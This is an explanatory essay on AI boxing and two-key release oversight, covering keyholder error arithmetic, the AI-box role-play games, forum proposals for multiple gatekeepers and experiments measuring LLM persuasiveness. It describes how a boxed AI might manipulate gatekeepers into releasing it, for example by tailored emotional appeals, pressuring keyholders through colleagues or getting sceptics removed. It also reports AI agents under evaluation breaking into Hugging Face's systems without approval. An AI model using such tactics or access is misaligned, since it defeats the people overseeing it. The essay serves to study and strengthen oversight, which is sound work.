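# Can one human gatekeeper safely hold a powerful AI? The case for two-key oversight and its nuclear model

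## The argument against a lone gatekeeper, and what a second key changes

AI boxing, also called AI confinement, means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a narrow channel, usually text. The aim is to get useful work from a system whose goals its developers have not been able to verify. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the Oracle AI, a form of boxed AI that only answers questions. They found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

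A boxed AI has a gatekeeper, a person with the authority and the means to release it. Release here means any decision that gives an AI system access, users or powers it did not have before, such as connecting it to the internet or opening it to a new class of customers. The two-key rule is a proposed safeguard against bad releases that requires two authorised people, the keyholders, to each approve a release before it happens. The rule is modelled on the launch of nuclear missiles by two officers with two keys.

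### The argument in premises

The case for the rule begins with what is wrong with having one gatekeeper.

1. A boxed AI is useful only if it communicates with somebody.
2. Somebody can release it. If one person can do so and nobody else need approve, that person has sole authority.
3. People make mistakes, some are corruptible, and some will give way to persuasion or threats.
4. If a gatekeeper with sole authority fails in any of these ways, the AI gets out, however good the rest of the box is.
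5. So a lone gatekeeper is a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, called a box that leaks no information "impossible, or at least pointless", and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the remark in arguing that boxing is unlikely to succeed. A paper on hostile messages from space, *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), points out that researchers who never talked to a boxed AI would gain nothing by running it. But they can limit how they communicate with it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) suggests that people should have no two-way conversations with an untrusted system past some level of intelligence, and that at a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. Each restriction makes the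 system less useful.

Premise 2 raises the question of why a person should decide at all if a program could check whether the system is safe. *On Controllability of AI* reproduces a proof that no program can do this for every case. Take any harmless program T, and build a larger program that runs T and then does something harmful. The larger program harms people if and only if T finishes. A general test for harm would therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no test can do that. The proof only rules out a test that works for every program, so engineers might still verify one particular system designed to be verified, but until they do, somebody has to judge on incomplete evidence.

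Evidence about how people supervise machines supports premise 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people who oversee AI systems tend to trust them more than they should, which is known as automation bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by the model's outputs as further problems. *The AGI Containment Problem* cites the AI-box games, in which one person plays the AI and persuades another to let it out.

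The two-key rule works by making premise 4 false, since one person's failure is no longer enough. How much safety this adds depends on the kind of failure.

### Mistake, misuse, persuasion

A gatekeeper who wants to refuse dangerous systems can still approve one by mistake, perhaps because she is tired, misreads a test result, or trusts the system too much. A second keyholder helps only if he can see what she missed, so a signature from someone who cannot read the test results gives no protection against mistakes. *Dual authorization*, as defined by the US standards institute NIST, requires at least two authorised persons, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task at hand. Under NIST's guidance on changes to computer systems, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, both people should also have the expertise to tell whether the change is correct,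 and both are accountable for it.

Misuse differs from mistake because the gatekeeper knows the release is wrong and approves it anyway, perhaps for money or a cause. With a second key in place, he needs an accomplice, and any colleague he approaches may report him. The colleague's honesty matters more here than her expertise. In its guidance on privileged commands, in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST presents the second approval as a defence against insiders and advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. A corrupt keyholder could instead try to deceive an honest partner into approving the release by mistake.

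In the remaining kind of failure, someone else, possibly the AI, persuades or coerces the gatekeeper into approving. *Interstellar communication. IX* describes an imagined conversation at night in which the AI talks to a guard about his daughter, who is dying of cancer. A second guard with no sick child would not feel the same pull, so the second key helps a good deal against an appeal fitted so closely to one person. It helps much less against an argument that works on most people. And once the AI has won over one keyholder, he can take the case to the other, who trusts him as a colleague. It would be safer if one of the two never talked to the system or to anyone it had persuaded. Two people are harder to coerce than one, though a threat to the whole organisation reaches both.

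These needs conflict. The person best able to spot a technical mistake is often a close colleague of the person who made it, but close colleagues are also the most likely to share her assumptions, hear the same arguments and take her word.

### The arithmetic of two keys

Suppose each keyholder has probability p of approving a release that should be refused, and the release goes ahead only if both approve. If their errors are independent, meaning that one's error makes the other's no more likely, the probability of a wrongful release is p × p = p². With p = 0.1, a lone gatekeeper lets through 10% of bad releases and the pair lets through 1%.

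A second key also makes wrongful refusals more likely. Suppose each keyholder independently refuses a release that deserves approval with probability q. Both must now approve it, which happens with probability (1−q)², so the probability of a wrongful refusal is 1 − (1−q)² = 2q − q². With q = 0.1, it rises from 10% to 19%.

Nobody has measured p or q for people deciding whether to release a dangerous AI, so the value 0.1 and every percentage calculated from it are illustrative.

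The rule generalises to k approvals out of n people. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, give the probability that a committee of n members approves a project when at least k must favour it and each does so with probability p:

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · pʲ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. With p = q = 0.1 and independent judgements the formula gives these figures:

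| Approvals needed | Wrongful release | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three keyholders looks like the best trade-off in the table. It beats the lone gatekeeper in both columns and still works when one keyholder is ill. But anyone who wants a release can try all three and needs to persuade only the two most pliable, which the formula doesn't account for.

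Whether the extra wrongful refusals are worth bearing depends on the stakes. In Sah and Stiglitz's model a fraction g of proposals are good and bring a gain G each, while the rest are bad and cost L each. Requiring both approvals does better than letting either person approve alone when

g · G · q(1−q) < (1−g) · L · p(1−p).

A line of algebra shows that the same condition decides between two keys and one gatekeeper. A second review changes the outcome only when the two people disagree, so two keys are better if the releases that one person approves and the other opposes would, on average, do more harm than good. If p and q are equal, they cancel, and the choice depends only on whether the expected loss from bad proposals exceeds the expected gain from good ones. If a bad release does a thousand times as much harm as a good one does good, two keys are better once more than about one proposal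 in a thousand is bad. For a routine software update with small losses, a single approver can be better under the same condition.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that enough fallible people, arranged correctly, could screen projects perfectly if their judgements are better than random. Only the cost of so many reviews prevents this. The result, like the 1% above, assumes that people's errors are independent of one another.

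### When both keyholders err together

Let r be the correlation between the two keyholders' errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always err together. Each error is a yes-or-no event with variance p(1−p), so the covariance between the two is r·p(1−p), and the probability that both wrongly approve becomes

p² + r·p(1−p).

For p = 0.1 and r = 0.5 this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. A second key that would have removed nine tenths of the risk now removes a little under half. (Wrongful refusals become rarer too. With the same correlation among those errors, the figure falls from 19% to 14.5%, because the keyholders disagree less.)

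We can think of r as the chance that the second keyholder copies the first one's judgement. Extra keys then soon add little protection. If all n keyholders share a single judgement with probability r, and otherwise judge independently, the risk is r·p + (1−r)·pⁿ. A third key lowers the risk from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of keys lowers it below 5%.

Analysts of nuclear power plants have used this algebra for over four decades. Their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, assigns pairs of human errors to one of five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite its five equations as one, in which the "degree of dependence" does the same job as r. For p = 0.1 the levels come out as follows:

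| THERP level | r | Second person errs, given that the first has | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The 5.5% is thus what a nuclear analyst would get for "high" dependence, but according to Yang and Park, the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its values. They say the handbook recommended revising the values as data came in, but analysts have kept using them unchanged. Yang and Park's own first estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, and each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. Each student performed both actions, so the data concern one person's successive errors, and r for two people checking each other is still a guess.

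Better guidance exists on what raises or lowers r. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), which covers another method of the same family, traces dependence to mindset, meaning a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one decision to the next. An operator who misunderstands the situation is more likely to make another error, while one who understands it but presses the wrong button is not. A checker who stands at the operator's shoulder, knows him well, trusts him and works without a form is likely to share the error. Replacing the checker with a different crew may not prevent this, since a whole organisation can hold the same mistaken belief.

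Whaley and Kelly argue that information good enough to change somebody's mind breaks dependence. Their example is a leak at a reactor during shutdown, after a relief valve had opened and stayed open. The operators caught it within 17 minutes. Whaley and Kelly also considered what would have happened if the operators had disbelieved their falling gauge readings. They put the dependence between that error and a failure at the next task, pumping water back in, at zero, because the falling water would soon have disturbed the pumps and set off alarms, making the operators think again. A second keyholder might get such a warning by running a different test, but not by reading only the first keyholder's summary.

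A common cause is anything that makes both keyholders fail together, such as a false report they both receive or a superior they share. The alert fatigue and time pressure in the external review of DeepMind's safety case can be common causes, since a launch date that hurries one keyholder usually hurries the other.

### Repetition

An AI that is refused may be able to try again. If every attempt carries a risk P of wrongful release, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful release in N attempts is 1 − (1−P)ᴺ. Over 100 attempts, a 1% risk becomes about 63%, and a 5.5% risk becomes more than 99%. A lone gatekeeper with p = 0.1 is more likely than not to have failed by the 7th attempt, two keyholders with correlation r = 0.5 by the 13th, and two independent keyholders by the 69th. A second key therefore delays failure, but not by much when the keyholders are correlated.

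Real attempts are not independent. People who have refused a request once tend to refuse it again, which makes the real risk lower than these figures suggest. An AI that learns from each refusal which arguments failed would make it higher. Either way, the number of attempts matters as much as the number of keys. To keep the total risk over 100 attempts to about 1%, the risk per attempt can be only 0.01%. Two independent keyholders achieve that only if each errs at most one time in a hundred.

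*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that people cannot approve every action when an AI system carries out long chains of them, and puts human decisions at defined points, according to how risky and how reversible the action is. This is a reason to keep two keys for a small number of decisions, and release is an obvious candidate. It would also help if a refused request stayed refused until its sponsors had new evidence.

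### Two to release, one to stop

Releasing the system should require both keyholders, but either one should be able to shut it down alone. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of failing to act when the system ought to stop, whether from misjudgement or because nobody can reach him. If a shutdown needs both keyholders, it fails 19% of the time. If either can order it alone, it fails only when both fail to act, which happens 1% of the time.

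*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) requires several qualified people to approve actions above a risk threshold but lets an authorised operator halt the system at any time. Under NIST guidance on privileged commands, organisations should likewise weigh the risk of dual authorisation where public safety needs an immediate response. One concern is that the 2025 proposal also lets operators "modify" what the system recommends. A lone operator who can modify an action may be able to enlarge it, which amounts to a release. Restarting a system after a stop is also a release and should need both keys.

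Letting any one keyholder stop the system has a drawback, because someone nervous, mistaken or malicious can shut it down when it was doing no harm. For a boxed AI, this usually means delay. The harm could be much greater once a hospital or power grid depends on the system, so the operators there would need a safe way to run without it before they gave every keyholder a stop button.

### Four questions for any two-key arrangement

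Two signatures on a form can stand for very different amounts of protection. The arithmetic and the ways of failing suggest what to ask.

1. Who holds the keys? Two people who answer to the same superior, or who both gain from the release, have a common cause of failure before they look at any evidence. It matters too whether each can understand what he is approving, and can refuse without losing his job.
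2. What does each keyholder see? If both rely on one report, an error in that report defeats both.
3. Do they judge separately? A keyholder who already knows that her colleague has approved may simply follow him, and r rises towards 1.
4. Is the action impossible without the keys? A lock that needs two keys physically prevents the action, whereas a written policy prevents it only while people obey. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that blocking one pathway to a catastrophe reduces the risk from that pathway, and that one must still examine alternative routes and shared weaknesses. For a boxed AI the alternative route is a flaw in the box. In July 2026 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and no keyholder had approved it.

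## The AI-box games and the proposal for several gatekeepers

The case against a lone gatekeeper rests on the assumption that some people will give in to persuasion. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to demonstrate this by playing a boxed AI in a text chat with a human gatekeeper. His AI-box games became a standard example in arguments about boxing. His rules also include an early sketch of a box with several gatekeepers, which members of internet forums developed further when discussing later games.

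### The game and its rules

The AI-box game grew out of a dispute about whether a person could resist an AI's persuasion. Some people thought developers could keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI far more intelligent than people would persuade somebody to let it out. Others usually answered that a determined gatekeeper could keep refusing, whatever the AI said.

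Yudkowsky offered to play the AI against a gatekeeper who could be as determined as he liked not to let him out. They would chat in private for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell played on these terms in March 2002 and let him out, as did David McFadzean in July, playing for $20.

The players in these two games had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may step out of the role to do so. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does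 not count, nor does obtaining something that a real AI could use to escape, such as a restricted internet connection.

After the game, the players may reveal who won, but they may reveal more only if both consent. Yudkowsky chose this rule because he expected people who learned what had persuaded a gatekeeper to decide that it would never have persuaded them.

### Later games

Word spread, and people began to offer Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. His *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three such games, which he played only after making sure that his opponents could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

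The gatekeepers of 2002 gave up $10 or $20 by releasing Yudkowsky, while the later ones stood to pay out thousands. A forum writer who claimed to be the later gatekeeper who gave in described entering the game determined not to care about the money, out of interest in Yudkowsky's methods. The writer doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive outside the game to hold out. Yudkowsky won one of the three later games, which fits that view, but the opponents had changed along with the stakes. McFadzean, one of the 2002 gatekeepers, had said he could imagine nothing that would persuade him, whereas Yudkowsky thought the later opponents were merely curious.

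The most persistent of the other people who took up the game was Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Tuxedage lost as the AI in January 2013. That September, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reported two wins: one as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and one as the AI against SoundLogic. Tuxedage lost twice more as the AI within the month and won twice more by the end of the year, for a total of three wins and three losses in that role. SoundLogic remained convinced for quite a while that releasing the AI was right, but no longer thought so after a fair amount of reflection.

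*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent game. Datawitch, a software engineer, at first thought the gatekeeper could not lose, so the game seemed a waste of time. After about four hours, Datawitch released Ra, who was playing the AI. The two lived together and had staked no money on the game.

In another game, the AI player conceded after two hours and twenty minutes without a release. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had let it send nanobots of its own design into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper won under Yudkowsky's rules, but each of these three grants would have counted as a release under a two-key rule.

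The AI player got out in seven of these fourteen games, but one half is not a reliable estimate of the success rate, because people write up the games that surprise them. Several commenters on Datawitch's report had won as gatekeepers, and one asked whether such predictable wins go unreported. In 2013 Tuxedage, who knew of many games, called AI victories the exception.

### How much the results prove

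On his rules page, Yudkowsky describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do bear on the claim he was disputing. If a person says that no text could ever persuade him, a single release proves him wrong. Showing how often the guards of a real AI would give in requires much better evidence than the games can supply, for several reasons.

The players were self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing. Such people might be unusually stubborn or unusually unprepared. Many later players came from a forum where the danger of AI was a common concern. A commenter on Datawitch's report suspected that some gatekeepers partly wanted the AI to get out so that others would take the danger seriously.

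Secrecy makes this hard to check. Another commenter pointed out that the published result would look the same if a gatekeeper had agreed to pretend or had taken a bribe. There is no sign that this happened. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone, and a reader who saw the log of SoundLogic's game confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. But a gatekeeper can keep to the rules and still release the AI for reasons that would not persuade someone guarding a real one. The commenter suggested letting a trusted third party read each log and answer a few set questions about it. Hal Finney had earlier suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm he was. Publishing the logs in full would be simpler, but it would change what people say. Datawitch, who had written things to Ra that were not meant for strangers, defended the secrecy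 for this reason.

Every gatekeeper also knew that there was no AI. Those who released their opponent lost only a little money and some pride, and two hours of argument can be tiring even when nothing dangerous is being guarded. Two of Datawitch's commenters tried to raise the stakes by offering to play gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player with more than a one-in-eleven chance of winning should expect to profit. The first commenter predicted that nobody would accept.

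Defenders of the games answer that the AI's side had worse handicaps. Datawitch argues that a real gatekeeper would have to hold out day after day, not just for two hours, that a real AI might get out without anybody's permission, and that Ra was not superintelligent. If a person can persuade a gatekeeper to let the AI out, a much better persuader should find it easier.

That reply is sound about skill, but it doesn't address the stakes. The human players succeeded with gatekeepers who had little to lose, and the games don't show how much harder the task becomes when a gatekeeper believes that lives depend on his answer. Yudkowsky's results for larger sums suggest that it may become a good deal harder. The games therefore give some support to the premise that people can give way to persuasion, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often. Researchers have since measured how far real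 AI models can shift people's views, which is better evidence on that point.

### One gatekeeper, by rule

Even taken at face value, the games don't test a second key, because Yudkowsky's rules exclude one. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and has both the physical means and the social right to do so. Yudkowsky remarks that a real AI might instead persuade a night janitor with a phone, but the game does not simulate that. One person plays the gatekeeper. He may ask the AI to rebut advice from imaginary friends, but he may not consult real ones or make the AI face an imaginary committee.

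The gatekeeper also has no independent evidence. If he says he is testing the AI's cure for cancer or reading its source code, the AI player decides what he finds. If he wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

These restrictions suited the dispute, which was about whether one person could keep saying no. They also removed a colleague's opinion, a test the AI cannot falsify, and time, which are most of what a careful organisation would rely on.

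Yudkowsky listed some other arrangements as future tests. In one, the AI must convince all or a majority of a committee. In another, a single player acts out the whole committee. In a third, each of several gatekeepers can physically free the AI, but they may do so only together. The AI can talk secretly with any of them, and that gatekeeper can report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. He also suggested a game in which the AI can win by getting the gatekeepers to accept a harmful gift, and an outside judge decides whether the gift is harmful. He advised anyone who tried these games to set aside much more time, and said he had no time to spare himself.

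No one appears to have reported running a version with a committee of gatekeepers. The closest case is the game of the hospital databases, in which the gatekeeper behaved like an official. He declared some requests illegal and said he had to check others with absent colleagues, then came back with questions. The AI player complained that everything took three times as long, but the gatekeeper still granted access to the hospital records. His colleagues were imaginary, and whether real ones would have stopped him is unknown.

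A proper test would need many games. Suppose lone gatekeepers gave in half the time. By the correlation formula, two independent gatekeepers would both give in 25% of the time, and a pair with r = 0.5 would both give in 37.5% of the time. Distinguishing these rates with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred games with pairs, plus many more with single gatekeepers to establish the 50% rate.

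### What forum writers proposed

Some people who read Tuxedage's reports in 2013 thought the set-up was careless. One of them replied to the January report that nobody with a background in security would call it competent. The commenter argued that if developers believe an AI is dangerous and persuasive, they should at least have several people present whenever anyone talks to it, and release it only if a significant number of them agree, because mutually suspicious people are much harder to convince than one person alone. The commenter did not blame Yudkowsky, since he was testing a level of security that people had actually proposed.

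The same writer added two conditions: the organisation should vet people carefully before trusting them, and it should relieve anyone who shows signs of being persuaded. It could enforce the rule with locks, guards or cryptography. Some cryptographic methods split a key into shares so that anyone with fewer than the required number learns nothing about the key, however much computing power they have. This makes release without the keyholders impossible or nearly so, but it doesn't stop the keyholders from agreeing to a bad release.

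Another reply listed the advantages a human has when playing the AI and proposed a way to deny each one to a real AI. Because an AI can adapt its case to a single gatekeeper, the reply suggested using several, some of whom the AI doesn't know about. In the simplest version, one person talks to the AI and a second, who has no other contact with either, reads the transcript. Both must agree to release the AI. Neither the AI nor the first gatekeeper knows who the second is, and they may not know that there is one.

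The writer proposed scheduled breaks and a compulsory delay before any release, to counter an AI that hurries the gatekeeper. A reader of the transcript could also call a break if the gatekeeper seemed to need one. SoundLogic is the only gatekeeper in the games on record as having reconsidered, which gives the proposal a little support, but a conviction that lasted "quite a while" would have outlasted a short break.

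Other readers would look for lies and inconsistencies. Each might follow a single line of argument and delay the release until satisfied that someone had examined that argument properly. Or the developers could give different gatekeepers separate copies of the AI with no shared memory, and let the readers compare what each copy told them.

Of these ideas, the hidden reader does the most to make the keyholders' errors independent. She has not spent hours talking with the AI, it can't shape its case to her, and the first gatekeeper can't lobby a person he has never heard of. But she sees only the transcript, so if the AI has invented a test result and nothing in the text gives it away, she will accept it just as he did.

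Contributors to a role-playing game's forum reached similar ideas by comparing the AI to a prisoner. One of them, Arenamontanus, passed on a colleague's observation that prisoners presumably argue for their release all the time, but very few get out that way. Byzantine Laser, in *The AI Box Experiment*, replied that prisons work in layers. A guard who wants to help a prisoner escape must still get him past another guard at the front door, who has probably never met the prisoner. This also deters the first guard, who is less likely to succeed and more likely to be held accountable. Similarly, people with little or no contact with the AI would control its connections to the outside world. Byzantine Laser guessed that gatekeepers would fail much less often in groups, especially groups of three or more.

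Arenamontanus acknowledged an obvious limit of the prison comparison, which is that prisoners are no cleverer than their guards. The comparison is more useful as an example of how to divide authority. Decivre, a third contributor, noted that prison psychologists talk to inmates every day but never hold the keys to the cells.

### The AI airlock

A later forum post, written when large language models were in wide use, proposed a procedure based on that separation and called it the AI airlock. Its author compared the lone gatekeeper to an executive, who decides fast and alone, and thought a decision this large belonged with something like a legislature. The author argued that the gatekeeper in the original game is isolated, has no clear goal, and is one step from disaster.

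Under the airlock proposal, one person talks to the AI but has no means of releasing it. The conversation's only purpose is to get help building a more trustworthy AI. Afterward, that person gives a committee a brief statement about what the AI said. If the members unanimously agree that the statement concerns only that purpose, one of them passes it to the outside world, while the AI stays where it is. A hostile AI would therefore have to win over the person it talks to and, through that person, a committee it cannot hear or answer.

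The author wanted everyone involved to take a drug that impairs long-term memory, so that nobody could carry out the AI's suggestions later. This is the weakest part of the plan, because the only effective drug the author could name was alcohol, which they conceded would make people easier to manipulate. The author also suggests rotating the staff, which would achieve some of the same effect without harming their judgement.

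Two other difficulties remain even with sober staff. First, a short statement can introduce a subtle error into the next AI that the researchers build, and a committee that sees only the statement cannot find the error. The author proposed questioning several different AIs and comparing their advice, assuming that each would mislead in a different way. Second, the procedure is slow, and the author expected competition to weaken it over time.

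### A slightly higher fence?

One commenter objected that adding gatekeepers would be like making a five-inch fence half an inch higher. The commenter argued that, to a superintelligence, a person is a causal system made of brain areas, and a group is several interacting copies of much the same thing. Someone else thought that the best techniques for persuading a trained person would hardly depend on who that person was. The defender of group assent conceded that such an AI would probably escape from a competent box too, and that following its advice would be extremely dangerous in any case, but said that "half an inch" underestimated the added protection by several orders of magnitude. When asked for evidence, the defender cited security practice but no test of persuasion.

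Both could be right, about different AIs. If an AI can persuade anyone it talks to 99% of the time, two independent keyholders will both give way 98% of the time, and it would take 459 to bring the chance that all of them give way below 1%. If it succeeds half the time, seven are enough. The fence objection holds only at the extreme, where the AI's success no longer depends on whom it is talking to. The claim that separate copies of an AI could work out what the others were saying and keep their stories consistent also holds only at that extreme. A commenter replied that each copy would be planning against people who had read conversations it had not, which is considerably harder than the ordinary game.

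Nobody can say with confidence how near the extreme a given system is. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that most people underestimate how persuasive AIs would be if they outperformed humans at all remote work. Its author bases this on exercises in which participants had to decide how persuasive such AIs would be, so it is evidence of what the participants expected, not of what any AI has done.

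One forum writer asked how anybody could train gatekeepers for such an opponent if the first failure might leave no chance to try again. The best answer in the discussion was to begin with weaker AIs and give the gatekeeper a release button that does nothing or, in a later version, switches the AI off. These trials would measure how often gatekeepers give in to AIs of known ability, which the role-play can't do. They would stop being informative once an AI could tell a dummy button from a real one, and the writer who proposed them accepted that no training would prepare gatekeepers for some AIs.

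### Weak points, pressure and complacency

Other critics said that more gatekeepers means more weak points. If an organisation would have picked its best person as sole gatekeeper, each person it adds lowers the average, and the AI can start with the weakest.

Whether adding a weaker gatekeeper raises the risk depends on whether one gatekeeper can release the AI alone. Suppose the best candidate would wrongly approve release 5% of the time and the second best 20%, and their errors are independent. If either can release the AI, the risk is 24%, and the critics are right. If both must approve, it is 1%. Even if their errors are correlated, the risk when both must approve can't exceed the better gatekeeper's own 5%, and this limit holds for an AI of any ability. A rule that gatekeepers may act "only in unison" gives little protection if each has the physical means to act alone, as in Yudkowsky's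 variant. In that variant, the AI could also threaten each gatekeeper by saying that another was about to give in, which would have no force if all of them had to agree.

The 5% ceiling depends on the assumption that the better gatekeeper judges as well with others as she would alone. Two of the objections are to this assumption.

The first is that a persuaded member will press the others. With the figures above, the second key would lose all its value if the better gatekeeper's chance of approving, once the AI had won over her colleague, rose from 5% to 25%. Above 25%, the pair would be worse than she was alone. A rise that large is plausible if the colleague is senior to her or has an honest, well-argued case. The AI needs no special talent for this, since people put pressure on each other anyway. The hidden reader is the strongest defence against this pressure.

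Removing gatekeepers who seem persuaded is also meant to help, but an AI could exploit the power to remove them. *Powerful misaligned AIs* describes an AI that tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. An AI that could do that to a keyholder might get her sceptical colleague replaced with someone easier to persuade. The forum proposals have no protection against this. A simple one would be to treat every removal as a refusal, so that the release is cancelled and the process starts over with a new keyholder.

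Complacency can lower everyone's standards at once. One commenter in the forum discussion worried that once developers know precautions exist, they may put less work into proving that the AI itself is safe. A critic compared the debate to choosing a chain for a bear that nobody should keep in the house. Others answered that people wear seatbelts and still drive carefully, and that programmers test code they have already proved correct. The worried commenter proposed working on the proof as though no precautions were possible, and then adding them.

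Keyholders can also grow complacent, each leaving the hard questions to the other. Two keyholders can each be somewhat less careful than a lone gatekeeper and still be safer as a pair. If a careful lone gatekeeper errs 10% of the time, two whose errors are independent could each err 31% of the time before the pair did worse. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is only 17%. Complacency, like pressure from a colleague, is a risk even with a mediocre AI. It may well be a greater risk with such an AI, because people who have never seen the box come close to failing have little reason to stay alert.

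## Experiments on people who face a persuasive AI

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how much real AI systems can change people's opinions and decisions. They had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, talk with thousands of paid participants, none of whom was guarding an AI. Two of the teams compared the results with those of human persuaders, and a third added a second watcher to the conversation.

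### A quiz with a paid persuader

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people recruited online. 888 of them took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct answers. A control group of 180 worked alone. The others chatted with a partner who tried to steer their answers. For 354 of them, the partner was another participant, who earned money for succeeding. For the other 354, it was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that the partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help.

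| Answers that followed the persuader | Human persuader | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 45.7% |

Claude's lead was about three times as large for false answers as for true ones. Part of that gap may arise because the control group, who worked alone, got about 70% of the questions right, which left more room to lower scores than to raise them. The 45.7% figure also overstates Claude's influence, since some of those people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. It is fairer to compare against the control group. Claude's false arguments lowered the share of correct answers by 15.1 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every seven questions, and the human persuaders' false arguments lowered it by 7.8 points.

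Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about one point with each further question, while the humans did not decline. The drop came mainly from false answers, where compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question. Compliance with its true answers did not fall significantly. Liu and colleagues also found that after quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

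If gatekeepers also learn from catching a boxed AI misleading them, the risk should fall with each repeated attempt. But the quiz takers could catch Claude only because they already knew some of the answers. A gatekeeper who can't check the AI's claims gets no such warning, and neither does one whose AI gives honest help for months and then misleads him once. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before they saw the data.

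A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a more mixed result. Quiz takers followed its false answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders in the first experiment, but it was not significantly more persuasive than those humans when arguing for true answers. This comparison is weaker because the two groups came from separate experiments, with no random assignment between them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in both experiments people had little to lose by changing their minds.

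### Debaters and canvassers

Online volunteers aren't especially skilled persuaders, even when paid. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger opponents. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

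The AI's strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 for ordinary volunteers, but the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of training with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

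The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus each participant chose to donate. The human persuaders were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while one with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, raised it by 21.3 pence.

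Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's messages may therefore protect the gatekeeper as well as restrict what the AI can send out. The AI still wouldn't be harmless, because a persuader as good as an elite debater can change minds.

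Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. A keyholder who reads only the conversation, even carefully, would probably do little better.

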